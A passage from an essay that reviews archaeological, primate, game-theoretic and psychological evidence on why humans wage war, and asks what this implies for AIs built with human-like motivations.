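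Crevecoeur and colleagues think that the community at the site suffered repeated raids or ambushes, although the site used to be a standard example of an early battle. About a quarter of the damaged skeletons had both healed and unhealed wounds, so those people had survived one attack before suffering another. The dead included men and women in nearly equal numbers, and projectiles had struck them from behind as often as from the front.

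According to Glowacki, Fry said in 2019 that the earliest evidence of war anywhere was no more than 10,000 years old. Jebel Sahaba is hard to reconcile with that claim, but it fits a milder shallow-roots view. The people there were probably partly settled, and a changing climate seems to have forced several groups to compete for the few habitable parts of the valley.

Nataruk, near Lake Turkana in Kenya, would be better evidence against the shallow-roots view, because the people who died there seem to have been mostly nomadic. In *Inter-group violence among early Holocene hunter-gatherers of West Turkana, Kenya*, Lahr, Rivera and colleagues (2016) concluded that a rival group massacred them 9,500 to 10,500 years ago. The team found the remains of 27 people, including twelve fairly complete skeletons, ten of which showed signs of a violent death. According to the University of Cambridge's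 *Evidence of a prehistoric massacre extends the history of warfare*, two men had stone points in their bodies, and one of the dead was a heavily pregnant woman whose hands and feet may have been tied. But pottery suggests that the victims' group stored food, which the attackers may have wanted.

A team at Arizona State University disputes that there was a massacre. *ASU team digs into archaeological argument* (2016) reports that the team thought the skulls had been cracked by soil pressing on them over thousands of years. They also thought that the bodies had been deliberately positioned and came from different periods, as in a cemetery. Mirazón Lahr, Rivera and colleagues answer in *Reply to Stojanowski et al* that one of these skulls has cracks spreading from two separate points of impact, and that the remains were scattered over 20,000 square metres with no sign of graves.

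Soil pressure cannot explain the stone points, and Arizona State's own account mentions an obsidian point stuck in a bone. So somebody almost certainly attacked people at Nataruk with projectiles. It is less certain that all 27 died in one attack.

There is very little skeletal evidence from earlier periods. Glowacki lists the African sites with human remains from the past 200,000 years, and most of those older than about 15,000 years have only teeth or fragments of bone. Many wounds also leave no mark on a skeleton. Among people killed in the wars between US troops and Native Americans, only about one arrow in three had damaged bone. Even when a skull has a spear point in it, we can't tell from the skull whether the killer came from the victim's own group or another one.

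Glowacki therefore thinks that we can infer little from the lack of early evidence. He points out that there is also hardly any skeletal evidence of Pleistocene women dying in childbirth, and nobody doubts that they did. The comparison is only partly right, because women have died in childbirth in every known society, which gives us an independent reason to assume that they did in the Pleistocene too. Researchers disagree about whether war is equally universal.

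The same problem affects his estimate of the amount of early war. Researchers have found signs of injury on 61 skeletons from before about 14,000 years ago, and Glowacki guesses that other groups caused 20 to 30 of these injuries. He bases this guess, which he calls "extremely rough", on the share of killings among recent foragers that were between groups, so it assumes that ancient foragers behaved like recent ones.

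In *The Origins of War* (2024), Hugo Meijer, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, reviews the archaeology of every major region that prehistoric humans reached. Meijer finds only partial support for each position. Lethal violence is very old in the human lineage, but relations between groups varied greatly from place to place and over time. In another article, *Janus faced* (2024), Meijer proposes that war and peace evolved together. On this account, early humans inherited a propensity for group killing from a chimpanzee-like ancestor. They used their skills for hunting together to kill other adults, and weapons later made them deadlier, but they also became tamer and better at communicating. This theory is more speculative and draws on genetics and the study of apes as well as archaeology.

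### Recent hunter-gatherers

Because ancient skeletons are so scarce, both sides rely heavily on descriptions of foragers from the past few centuries. In an influential 2013 study in *Science*, Fry and Patrik Söderberg searched books about 21 mobile foraging societies for accounts of particular killings and found 148. Only 34% of these were between groups, and Fry and Söderberg concluded that such foragers "are not particularly warlike".

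Glowacki's main objection is that the data record zero war deaths for any society whose book did not describe specific deaths in war. The Yukaghir of Siberia look peaceful in the data, although the book about them describes them looking out for two neighbouring peoples "in order to kill them" and posting guards against raids. The Paiute of North America also score zero, although the source mentions armour, raids and scalping. This objection is convincing, because the lack of a recorded number of deaths does not show that nobody died. When the anthropologist Raymond Hames removed the unclear cases, the share of killings between groups rose to 50.8%.

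Other surveys have found war nearly everywhere. One from 1978 found that 90% of foraging societies had war more often than "rarely or never". But Rutar, a sociologist at the University of Maribor, thinks that probably only a minority of nomadic hunter-gatherer societies had war, or hardly any. He thinks the disagreement comes partly from definitions and from surveys that group nomadic foragers with settled ones, but mostly from how researchers choose their societies and sources.

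It is also unclear how much recent foragers resemble ancient ones. Many of the peaceful groups lived among stronger farmers or under a state, and may have avoided war because they could not win one. The Semai of Malaysia, perhaps the most famous example, seem to have feared their neighbours. Glowacki prefers evidence from foragers who lived among other foragers, as in Australia before colonisation. He and Wrangham studied six such regions and found signs of war in all of them, but did not report how often it happened.

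If crowding causes war, denser populations should be more violent, but the evidence is mixed. In a sample of 30 societies, Fry and colleagues found that war was more common among foragers with higher population densities. A broader study of 87 societies found no such link. In the Nile Valley, a study of 382 skeletons found more violent injuries among the sparse early populations than the denser later ones, the opposite of what the shallow-roots view predicts. However, the early sites include Jebel Sahaba, so a single very violent cemetery may account for part of the difference.

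Glowacki continued the argument in 2025 with *Robust evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers participated in war*, a comment in *Evolution and Human Behavior* on a new article by Fry. His position is more moderate than the title may suggest, because he thinks that small-scale war and cooperation between groups are both older than farming. Foragers in southern Africa were exchanging eggshell beads across more than 3,000 kilometres tens of thousands of years ago, which would have been difficult if strangers always fought when they met.

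### Looking for war in living minds

Because skeletal evidence is scarce, Henrikas Bartusevičius of the Peace Research Institute Oslo has tested living people instead. CORDIS's *Adapted to War*, a progress report on his project for the European Commission, sets out the reasoning. Any war before farming probably consisted of ambushes and chance encounters. People who could quickly notice a group of hostile men, count them and judge their strength would have been more likely to survive. If such encounters were common for long enough, humans today should be especially good at these tasks.

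Bartusevičius, Amini Hajibashi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 hypotheses of this kind in *Evidence from over 30 studies suggests the existence of evolved adaptations*. They ran 25 exploratory studies with about 5,000 people in the United States, then registered their predictions and ran 7 more studies with about 12,000 others. Participants saw simple computer-drawn pictures of a group of men. In some pictures the men all faced the same way, as if acting together, and in others the same men faced different directions.

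In one task, two pictures flashed on a screen and a marker then appeared where one of them had been. People respond faster when they are already attending to the right spot, so their reaction times reveal which picture caught their attention. In another task, a group of figures appeared for 0.4 seconds and participants said how many there were. The project's website, *Evolved Adaptations to War in Humans*, gives these results:

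| Picture | Result |
|---|---|
| Coordinated men compared with uncoordinated men | 4.0 milliseconds more attention |
| Coordinated women compared with uncoordinated women | 0.9 milliseconds, indistinguishable from zero |
| Coordinated men | 76.6% counted correctly |
| Uncoordinated men | 75.6% counted correctly |
| Coordinated women | 75.1% counted correctly |
| Plain black dots | 77.6% counted correctly |

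The preregistered studies supported 11 of the 14 hypotheses, although the website lists one of the 11 as only partly supported. People rated larger groups as more formidable, as expected. Male participants counted faster and more accurately than female participants, who more often overestimated the size of a group.

These effects are very small. The 4-millisecond difference was barely statistically significant, with a 4.9% probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Bartusevičius and colleagues reply that they used plain figures on purpose and that a real encounter should have a stronger effect. But the failed hypotheses are a bigger problem for the idea of an adaptation for war. The researchers expected people's own strength, and the support they could call on, to affect how formidable a group looked to them, but neither did. Someone deciding whether to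 fight needs to compare the two sides, and the experiments found no evidence that people did this.

Fast detection of groups of men is also not enough to show where the ability came from. All the participants lived in the United States, and they could have learned from films, sport or the street that a group of men acting together might be dangerous. The team is now repeating the core experiments in 30 countries. Large differences between countries would suggest learning. Similar results would favour evolution but would not rule out learning, because groups of men may be more dangerous than other groups in every country. *The Evolutionary Psychology of War* argues more generally that experiments alone cannot conclusively establish what ancestral conditions were like.

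An adaptation for defence is also different from a motive to attack. A rabbit can be quick to notice foxes without wanting to hunt them. If human ancestors needed protection from bands of men, some of those ancestors must have formed the bands, so a confirmed adaptation for defence would be indirect evidence of past war. It would be much weaker evidence about whether people today have an evolved motive to attack others, which matters more for an AI with human-like motivations.

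### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to humans, and all three share an ancestor that lived 6 to 9 million years ago. Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups and take over their territory. In 2026 researchers reported an unusual case in which chimpanzees killed others that had until recently belonged to their own group.

The chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, were the largest known chimpanzee group. For the first two decades of research, they moved freely between smaller parties and had friendships across the group. In 2014, several adult males who may have linked the group's two main clusters died. The following year, the male hierarchy changed and the clusters began to avoid each other. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* reports that by 2018 the chimpanzees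 had split into a Western group of 83 and a Central group of 107.

*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) records 24 attacks by chimpanzees from the Western group in the years after the split. By 2024 they had killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants. Some of the attackers had fed, groomed and patrolled with their victims for years. Aaron Sandel, the anthropologist who led the study, said, "The new group identities are overriding cooperative relationships that had existed for years."

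According to the news site Mongabay, the researchers put the death rate in the Central group at about 3,376 per 100,000 a year, more than 30 times the median for killings between chimpanzee groups. Even that median, about 100, is roughly five times the estimated average rate of conflict deaths among humans between 1400 and 2000.

These chimpanzees had no language, ethnicity or ideology, so the case shows that apes can turn companions into enemies without them. Sandel therefore suggests that cultural differences may matter less in human conflict than people assume, and that changes in personal relationships may be more basic. But the case does not show how often humans turn on companions, or that they inherited the tendency. Genetic evidence suggests that such splits among chimpanzees happen only about once in 500 years. The only other reported case, at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, is disputed,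 partly because researchers had been feeding the animals, which nobody did at Ngogo.

Researchers still don't know why the Ngogo group split. Michael Wilson, a primatologist at the University of Minnesota who did not take part in the study, suggests that competition for food or territory may have helped change the chimpanzees' relationships. Sandel suspects they were not short of food. Both object to calling the conflict a civil war, as many news reports did.

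Bonobos are the main reason to doubt that humans inherited war from apes. Nobody has reported bonobos killing members of another group, and some groups share food and groom each other when they meet. But male bonobos attack each other more often than male chimpanzees do, and encounters between groups can also turn violent. At Lomako, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 35% of encounters between groups involved physical aggression, and at Kokolopori 15% ended in injury. During three months at LuiKotale, researchers saw 19 encounters, and bonobos joined forces in large-scale aggression in 47% of them. In one case, several females repeatedly bit a mother from another group while she tried to protect her infant.

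Bonobos are sometimes hostile to outsiders but seem to stop short of killing them. Glowacki describes two possible reasons. Female bonobos form strong alliances that may keep males from ganging up, and bonobos seem to compete less for food, so they would gain less from killing neighbours. But researchers have studied bonobos for less time than chimpanzees, and may yet see a group of bonobos kill an outsider.

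Nobody knows whether the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos was more like a chimpanzee or a bonobo, and it may not have been much like either. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated only about 2 million years ago, yet chimpanzees are now far more lethal. Chimpanzee groups also differ from one another, with those in East Africa generally killing more than those at the best-studied western site. If behaviour can change that much in 2 million years, the behaviour of an ancestor that lived at least 6 million years ago is weak evidence about humans today. Glowacki therefore rejects the strong claims that humans inherited either war or peace from that ancestor, and bases his argument on the more recent past.

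### What each position means for AI

The evidence best supports a position between the two extremes. Before farming began, some people killed members of other groups and others traded with them peacefully, but nobody knows how common either was 100,000 years ago. This uncertainty doesn't affect step 1 of the argument from history, because neither side denies that living humans share an evolved psychology that includes sympathy. The counterexamples in step 2, such as the Rwandan genocide, also don't depend on how foragers behaved in the Pleistocene.

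If the deep-roots view is right, a full copy of human motivations would include some that evolved for killing outsiders. That would count against Hanson's relaxed view of AIs that resemble humans in general, although Wrangham himself writes that "while war is not inevitable, conscious effort is needed to prevent it". Byrnes would have good reason to leave out hostile drives, but might find it difficult. Robert Foley, one of the Nataruk researchers, thinks human aggression and human care may be "two sides of the same coin". If loyalty to one's own group and hostility to others evolved as one mechanism, a designer may not be able to copy only the loyalty.

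The shallow-roots view is less reassuring about AI than it sounds. It implies that people with human motives can live without war in the right conditions, but an AI would operate in the modern world, which has the conditions that Fry and others blame for war, such as hierarchy and wealth worth seizing. And if war is a by-product, ordinary fear, loyalty and ambition were enough to lead people to genocide, without a special drive to kill outsiders. Removing hostile drives from an AI would then protect us less than Byrnes hopes, because the remaining motives could still lead to violence.

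## Why do groups that want the same things fight?

Ordinary motives can lead to violence because two people may want the same thing when only one of them can have it. Immanuel Kant gave an example in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V both wanted to rule Milan, and Kant repeats a pledge that Francis supposedly made: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". The two men fought several wars over the city.

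Kant disagreed with philosophers who thought the desire for happiness could serve as a moral law because everyone has it. He replied that each person wants his own happiness, so if everyone treated that desire as a law, the result would be "the extreme opposite of harmony". Two people's aims may happen to be compatible, but not just because both people want to be happy.

### Same desires, compatible desires and shared goals

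Francis and Charles each had a self-regarding desire, meaning one that refers to the person who has it. Both would have expressed it as "that I rule Milan", so in one sense they had the same desire. But "I" referred to a different man in each case, and no outcome could satisfy both.

Two desires are compatible if both people can get what they want at once. People share a goal if one outcome, such as the end of smallpox, would satisfy all of them no matter who brings it about. Francis and Charles would have shared a goal if both had simply wanted Milan to be governed well, although they might still have disagreed about who should govern it.

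Rulers can also have different desires that are compatible. If Francis had cared only about Venice, he would have been less like Charles and easier for Charles to live beside. So similar motives sometimes make peace harder. But different motives don't guarantee peace, because rulers with quite different aims may need the same farmland and ports.

Some common human desires compare as follows:

| Desire | Can two people both satisfy it? |
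|---|---|
| Food ("that I eat") | Yes, if there is enough |
| Rank ("that I stand above everyone else") | No |
| Revenge ("that the person who hurt me suffers") | Yes, but both get hurt |
| Love of one's own children ("that my children do well") | Yes, unless the children need the same scarce thing |

None of these desires is a shared goal. A good harvest can make two people's desires for food compatible, but greater wealth can't do the same for their desires for rank, because only one person can be at the top of a ranking. A society can reduce this problem by having many rankings, so that the best archer doesn't have to compete with the best singer. Even compatible desires don't ensure peace, since two feuding families can both get the revenge they want by each avenging a murder with another.

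Love of one's own children is among the kindest human motives. It is unselfish but still self-regarding in the sense above, because different parents love different children. If two parents each have a sick child and there is only one dose of medicine, their devotion puts them in conflict. Loyalty to a nation or tribe is self-regarding in the same way, because each person wants their own people to be safe. Hinton's maternal AI would avoid this problem only if it regarded people, rather than copies of itself, as its children.

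### Gain, fear and reputation

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that two people who want the same thing become enemies if they can't both have it. He named three main causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; distrust (he called it "diffidence"), which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. Someone who plants crops and builds a good house can expect others to join forces and take them, and whoever takes them then faces the same danger from the next invader. People who care about reputation may fight over what Hobbes called "trifles", such as a word, a smile or a different opinion.

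All three are ordinary motives. Hobbes traced glory to each man's wish that his companions value him as highly as he values himself. This is close to what Byrnes calls Approval Reward, one of the two drives he most wants to give an AI. If Hobbes is right, the same wish for approval that makes people considerate also makes them dangerous to anyone who shows them contempt.

### Why not divide the land?

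James Fearon, one of the two researchers who counted ethnic violence in Africa, asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why two sides ever go to war when both know that it will harm them. Whatever division of land a war leads to, the two sides could have agreed on it beforehand without fighting.

Suppose A and B both want a piece of land worth 100. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and the war does damage worth 10 to each side.

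1. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war.
2. B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from war.
3. B is therefore better off with any peaceful division that leaves it more than 30, which means that A gets less than 70.
4. So any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both.

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If the land is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and the costs of war are *c*A and *c*B, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is the sum of the two costs, here 20. A settlement inside the range need not be fair. If A were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, as can happen when the victims cannot fight back, A would accept only B's complete surrender.

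Fearon assumes that leaders don't like to gamble with their countries, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. He also assumes that they don't enjoy fighting. Enjoyment would offset the losses from war, and if it outweighed both sides' losses, there would be no bargaining range. Byrnes's plan to leave Provocation Reward out of an AI would therefore remove one obstacle to peace.

Some prizes are hard to divide, such as the title of Duke of Milan, which only one man could hold. Fearon argues that one side can usually pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) adds that war is itself a kind of lottery, and one that destroys part of the prize. If A and B instead drew lots with a 60% chance for A, A could expect 60 and B 40, compared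 with 50 and 30 from war. But the loser might refuse to hand over the land.

Francis did something similar. Charles's army captured him in 1525, and the next year he signed a treaty giving up his claim to Milan to go free. He broke the treaty once he was home.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem arises when a settlement would suit both sides, but one cannot trust the other to keep it later. This can cause a war even if each side knows the other's strength and aims exactly.

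Now suppose the land yields 100 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the land for both. War still costs each side 10. A has a 0.9 chance of winning now, but B is growing, and by the second period A's chance will be 0.2.

1. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170.
2. If A waits, B could fight in the second period and expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. B will therefore refuse any division that leaves it less than 70, so A can get at most 30.
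3. The most A can get from peace is all 100 now and 30 later, or 130.
4. Since 170 is more than 130, A attacks.

Yet both sides would prefer a deal. B can expect only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 from the war, so the two sides together expect 180 out of a possible 200. If they agreed that A should have 180 and B 20, each would gain 10. But B would have to let A have 80 in the second period and keep only 20, although by then it could expect 70 from fighting. A would therefore be unwise to rely on B's promise, even if B made it sincerely.

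Powell's general rule is that war follows if the rising side's gain in power is larger than the surplus from peace, which is the amount left over after each side receives what it could expect from fighting now. In the example, B can expect 10 from fighting now and 70 from fighting later. That gain of 60 is larger than the surplus, which is 200 − 170 − 10 = 20. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, B's gain would also be 20, and A would have nothing to gain by attacking. So the danger comes from large, fast shifts in power, and the same would be true of bargaining between people and increasingly capable AIs.

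Neither example involves hatred or alien values. A and B could have identical motives and understand each other perfectly. They could even like each other, up to a point. Fearon's model does not include sympathy, but it can be added. Suppose A values each unit B receives at a fraction *s* of a unit of its own. War is then worth 170 + 10*s* to A, and peace is worth at most 130 + 70*s*, so peace is better only if *s* is more than two thirds. If B has the same sympathy for A, and is therefore willing to concede more later, *s* still has to be more than one half. It is hard to think of a nation that has valued a rival's gains at half its own. Weaker sympathy would still help prevent war when power is shifting more slowly.

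Fearon sees this kind of problem in the origins of the First World War. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised not to press Austria, Germany's ally, too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break that promise, and nobody could have enforced it. On Fearon's account, a declining power fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, so Germany had a reason to fight even if it did not expect Russia to invade. He thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war alone, because at first they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

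Commitment problems can also arise when attacking first brings a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. In the earlier example of land worth 100, suppose that A has a 0.75 chance of winning if it attacks and a 0.45 chance if B does. A then wants at least 65 to stay peaceful, but B will not let A have more than 55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself. He finds no leaders, even in 1914, who thought they had to attack no matter how the diplomatic dispute was settled.

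Sometimes the disputed land is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns cared little about the islands but refused, partly because they expected him to use any concession to press for more. The Soviet Union invaded that winter, although both governments had clearly wanted to avoid a war.

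### Bluffing

The examples so far assume that both sides know the odds, but governments keep their strength and plans secret. Suppose that in the first example A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8 and B thinks its own is 0.7. A then expects 70 from war and B expects 60, so no division of 100 can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

They could solve this by telling each other what they know, but both have a reason to lie. Suppose A knows the odds, 0.6, but doesn't know whether a war would cost B 10 or 35, and thinks each equally likely. If A demands 70, B will accept in either case. If A demands 95, B will accept if its cost is 35 and fight if its cost is 10, and A expects 50 from a war. Demanding 95 is therefore worth 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 50 = 72.5 to A, which is more than 70, so A demands 95 and accepts an even chance of war. B could say that its cost is 10, but A would ignore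 this because B would say the same if its cost were 35.

German leaders did not take Russia's warnings seriously in July 1914. Before Russian officials said they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Ten years earlier, Russia had made a similar mistake about Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

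Fearon thinks governments also fight to build a reputation. A small nation may choose a war it expects to lose, as Finland and the Chechens did, to show that it is hard to subdue. People can therefore fight over reputation, Hobbes's third cause, in order to be safer later, which is his second.

If people use their own minds as models of others, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, they should judge a human opponent's resolve better than an alien's. A shared psychology helps less with judging an opponent's weapons and plans. Better understanding can also make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and decided to fight as it became surer. He also thinks bluffing is a poor explanation of long wars. After five years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began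 between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least that long.

### The security dilemma

Two groups may become enemies even if neither wants anything that belongs to the other. One group arms because it is afraid. Its neighbours can't tell whether the weapons are for defence, so they arm too, and the first group now has more to fear. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The danger is greatest when defensive and offensive forces look alike and when attacking is easier than defending.

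Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, applies the idea to ethnic groups that suddenly have to protect themselves because their state has collapsed. Such groups have few heavy weapons, so their strength depends mostly on how many people will fight and how loyal they are to one another. A group's solidarity can therefore look like a military threat. When its politicians and journalists retell the story of past massacres to hold the group together, the neighbours may think it is preparing to commit a new one, and they begin to tell such stories themselves.

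Posen's main case is the war between Serbs and Croats as Yugoslavia broke up. Each side could see its own actions as precautions. Both remembered the Second World War, in which, by his figures, nearly 500,000 Serbs and about 200,000 Croats died. In the spring of 1990 Croatia's government reclassified its Serb residents as a minority and asked them to take a loyalty oath. It also planned to replace Serb police officers with Croats. In August, Serbs in the Croatian region of Dalmatia held a referendum on cultural autonomy and put up armed roadblocks to protect it. By October the Yugoslav army was confiscating the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defence force, and the Croats sped up their own preparations.

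Geography made this worse, because many Serbs in Croatia lived in scattered pockets that Serbia could rescue only by attacking. Serbia was much stronger at first, but Croatia was gaining money, allies and recognition abroad. This resembles the second worked example, with Serbia as A. Posen concludes that in such conditions "very little nationalist rabble-rousing" is enough to create great danger.

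Yugoslavia is not a pure example of a security dilemma, though, which strictly requires that neither side wants to expand. Posen himself lists signs of hostile intent, such as Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević's decision to end the autonomy of the provinces of Kosovo and Vojvodina. Fear is probably a better explanation for many ordinary Serbs' and Croats' support for the war than for Milošević's aims.

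Posen also predicted that Russia and Ukraine would be less likely to fight. Both had nuclear weapons on their soil, their shared history was less bloody, and most Russians in Ukraine lived in areas that Russia could easily reach. But he warned that a Ukraine without nuclear weapons would be weaker and would rely more on nationalism, which could be dangerous. Ukraine had given up the weapons by 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, so Posen's warning has proved more accurate than his first prediction. The invasion is doubtful evidence for the security dilemma, since Ukraine was in no position to attack Russia, and a desire for territory or prestige explains the invasion at least as well as fear does.

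In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) goes further than Posen and argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma, which almost always leads them to compete. Even if this is true, it does not explain why only some rivals go to war, because great powers compete far more often than they fight.

### Can a group want anything?

All these arguments treat a group as if it were one person with one set of desires. Brubaker, in *Ethnicity without Groups*, calls this habit "groupism" and objects to talk of "the Serbs" or "the Croats" as though each were a uniform body with its own interests and will.

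Brubaker's point is a good objection to careless language, but Fearon's argument does not depend on ethnic groups. It applies to any organisation that can make a decision and carry it out, such as a government, an army or a militia. Some smaller societies can do this too, as the Moriori did at their council in 1835. Brubaker's point is a stronger objection to Posen's argument, which is about groups that have only just begun to organise themselves.

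Another objection is that leaders often profit from wars that ruin their followers. Fearon agrees that this is very important in practice and leaves it out only to keep his question simple. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political bias and war*, compare a leader's potential gains and losses from a war with those of the whole country. If the two match and both countries can enforce a treaty, some payment from one to the other will always prevent war. But war can't be prevented this way if a leader's share of the gains is large enough compared with the risks.

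Powell shows that a struggle for power inside a country can have the same effect. In the first example, A and B dispute 100 units of land and A has a 0.6 chance of victory. Suppose that whoever rules A keeps everything A gets, and that the present ruler has a 50% chance of staying in power after a peaceful settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 44 to the ruler, even if the ruler bears the whole cost. A settlement that gives A *x* units is worth only 0.5*x* to the ruler, who will therefore reject anything below 88. B will not offer more than 70, so they fight. This is also a commitment problem, because the ruler's rivals at home cannot credibly promise to share the land with a ruler they have removed. The ruler's ambition is an ordinary human motive, so this objection changes the explanation of war but does not make human motives look safer.

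Leaders are also less rational than the models assume. Fearon replies that nobody can tell how much irrationality matters without first working out what rational leaders would do. But he also gives evidence against his own assumption that leaders are rational. If they were fully rational, an enemy's refusal to back down would sometimes make them less confident of winning, and he knows of no clear case where it did. Overconfidence may therefore cause more wars than secrecy does.

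The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon concedes part of this, since secrecy and the lack of a world government are always present and wars are not. The models are more useful for identifying what raises the risk of war, such as a rapid shift in power, than for predicting when one will start. They also explain more convincingly why leaders choose war than why thousands of other people, who will gain little from it, are willing to do the killing.

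## Why do people with normal sympathies take part in mass killing?

Most of the men who killed Tutsi in Rwanda in 1994 were farmers, and most had wives and children. Nobody has shown that they loved their families less than other people do. If they had normal sympathies, those sympathies either didn't extend to their Tutsi neighbours or were too weak to stop them from killing. To learn how this begins, psychologists have studied people divided into groups so trivial that nobody could have a reason to fight over them.

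### Favouring one's own group

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist who had lost most of his family in the Holocaust, wanted to know how little it takes to make people discriminate. Around 1970 he and his colleagues tested 64 schoolboys in Bristol, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. Some boys guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, and others said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. As Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect*, the experimenters told each boy privately which group he was in, such as the overestimators or the Klee group. They had assigned the boys to groups at random, but the boys thought the groups were based on their answers.

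Each boy then divided points worth money between two other boys, knowing only which groups they belonged to. He could not give himself any. In one task he could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to a member of the other, or 7 and 1, or something in between. Both recipients did better with 19 and 25, but that choice gave the other group more. The boys consistently favoured their own group, even when this made the total smaller. Tajfel thought they cared more about winning, which only one group can do, than about how much their group got.

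Tajfel and Turner (1979) concluded that a real conflict of interest between groups is often enough to make people discriminate, but is not necessary. Later experiments have mostly supported this. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 study that found discrimination without such a conflict in all 20 countries it covered, though it was stronger in some than in others. People favour their own group more when reminded of loyalty or competition, and less when reminded of equality.

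In 2014 Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined the results of 212 experiments and found that people cooperated more with members of their own group (the in-group) than with outsiders (the out-group). The difference was fairly small, at 0.32 standard deviations. If generosity follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about an insider would be more generous than one about an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no favourites. The difference was only 0.19 when people gave money away, but 0.42 in games where each player's result depended on what the other did. People therefore seem to favour insiders partly because they expect insiders to cooperate in return.

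*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) tested 18,411 people using real nationalities instead of invented groups. In each of 12 rounds, participants had 10 units of money and decided how many to give to a partner, who would receive double. The partner had the same choice, so the pair did best if both gave everything, but each could gain by keeping the money. In every country people gave more to compatriots than to foreigners and strangers. The difference averaged 0.22 standard deviations and was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries. It was about as large when choices were private as when participants expected them to appear online, so people were not favouring compatriots just to look good.

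Most participants played for imaginary money, although real payments made no difference in the three countries where the researchers tried them. Participants gave away about 41% of their money on average, and gave only a little less to foreigners than to compatriots, but nothing in these games resembles a massacre.

### Loyalty without hatred

The psychologist Marilynn Brewer argues in *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999) that favouring one's own group is largely independent of wishing harm to another. She draws on a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa that she carried out with Donald Campbell. Almost every group rated itself as more trustworthy, friendly and honest than the others. One person they interviewed said, "we have our ways and they have their ways." The correlation between a group's opinion of itself and the distance it wanted from outsiders was essentially zero. If loyalty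 brought hostility with it, groups with a higher opinion of themselves should have wanted more distance.

Experiments that separate the wish to help one's own group from the wish to hurt outsiders also suggest that the first is more common. In 2008 Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv let people give money to either of two funds. Both helped the giver's group equally, but one also took money from a rival group. Most of those who gave chose the fund that did no harm. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, as well as Romano and colleagues, also found that people were favouring insiders rather than trying to hurt outsiders. Brewer adds that in experiments like Tajfel's the favouritism nearly disappears when people hand out penalties instead of rewards, but later studies have not always found this.

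Favouritism can do serious damage without any hatred. An official who gives every job to his own people leaves everyone else unemployed, even if he wishes the others well. *With malice toward none* (2014) argues that unequal treatment comes at least as easily from helping an advantaged group as from harming a disadvantaged one.

Loyalty can also turn into hatred, and Brewer describes several ways this happens. As a group grows, its customs may come to seem like moral laws, and its members may then despise people who do not follow them. Contempt alone usually makes people keep their distance, so two groups can despise each other for generations without fighting. It becomes dangerous when some change forces them together. Feeling threatened can also turn loyalty into hostility. In one South African study, Black participants who identified more strongly with their own group were more hostile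 to Afrikaners, with whom they felt in conflict, but not to English-speaking whites. Brewer doubts that a shared enemy reliably unites two groups, because working together requires a trust that they may not have.

### How altruism and hostility could evolve together

Parochial altruism combines sacrifice for one's own group with hostility to outsiders, and natural selection does not easily explain either trait. People who share their food or die in battle should leave fewer children than neighbours who do neither, and people who are hostile to outsiders lose chances to trade. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) used a computer simulation to test whether the two traits could spread together even if neither could spread alone.

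The simulation has 20 groups of 26 people. Each person is either altruistic or selfish and either hostile to outsiders or tolerant of them, and children inherit these traits. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 that all 26 members share, and so gets back less than a tenth of what they gave up. Tolerant people gain from peaceful contact with tolerant people in other groups. Only people who are both altruistic and hostile will fight, because selfish people won't risk death for the group.

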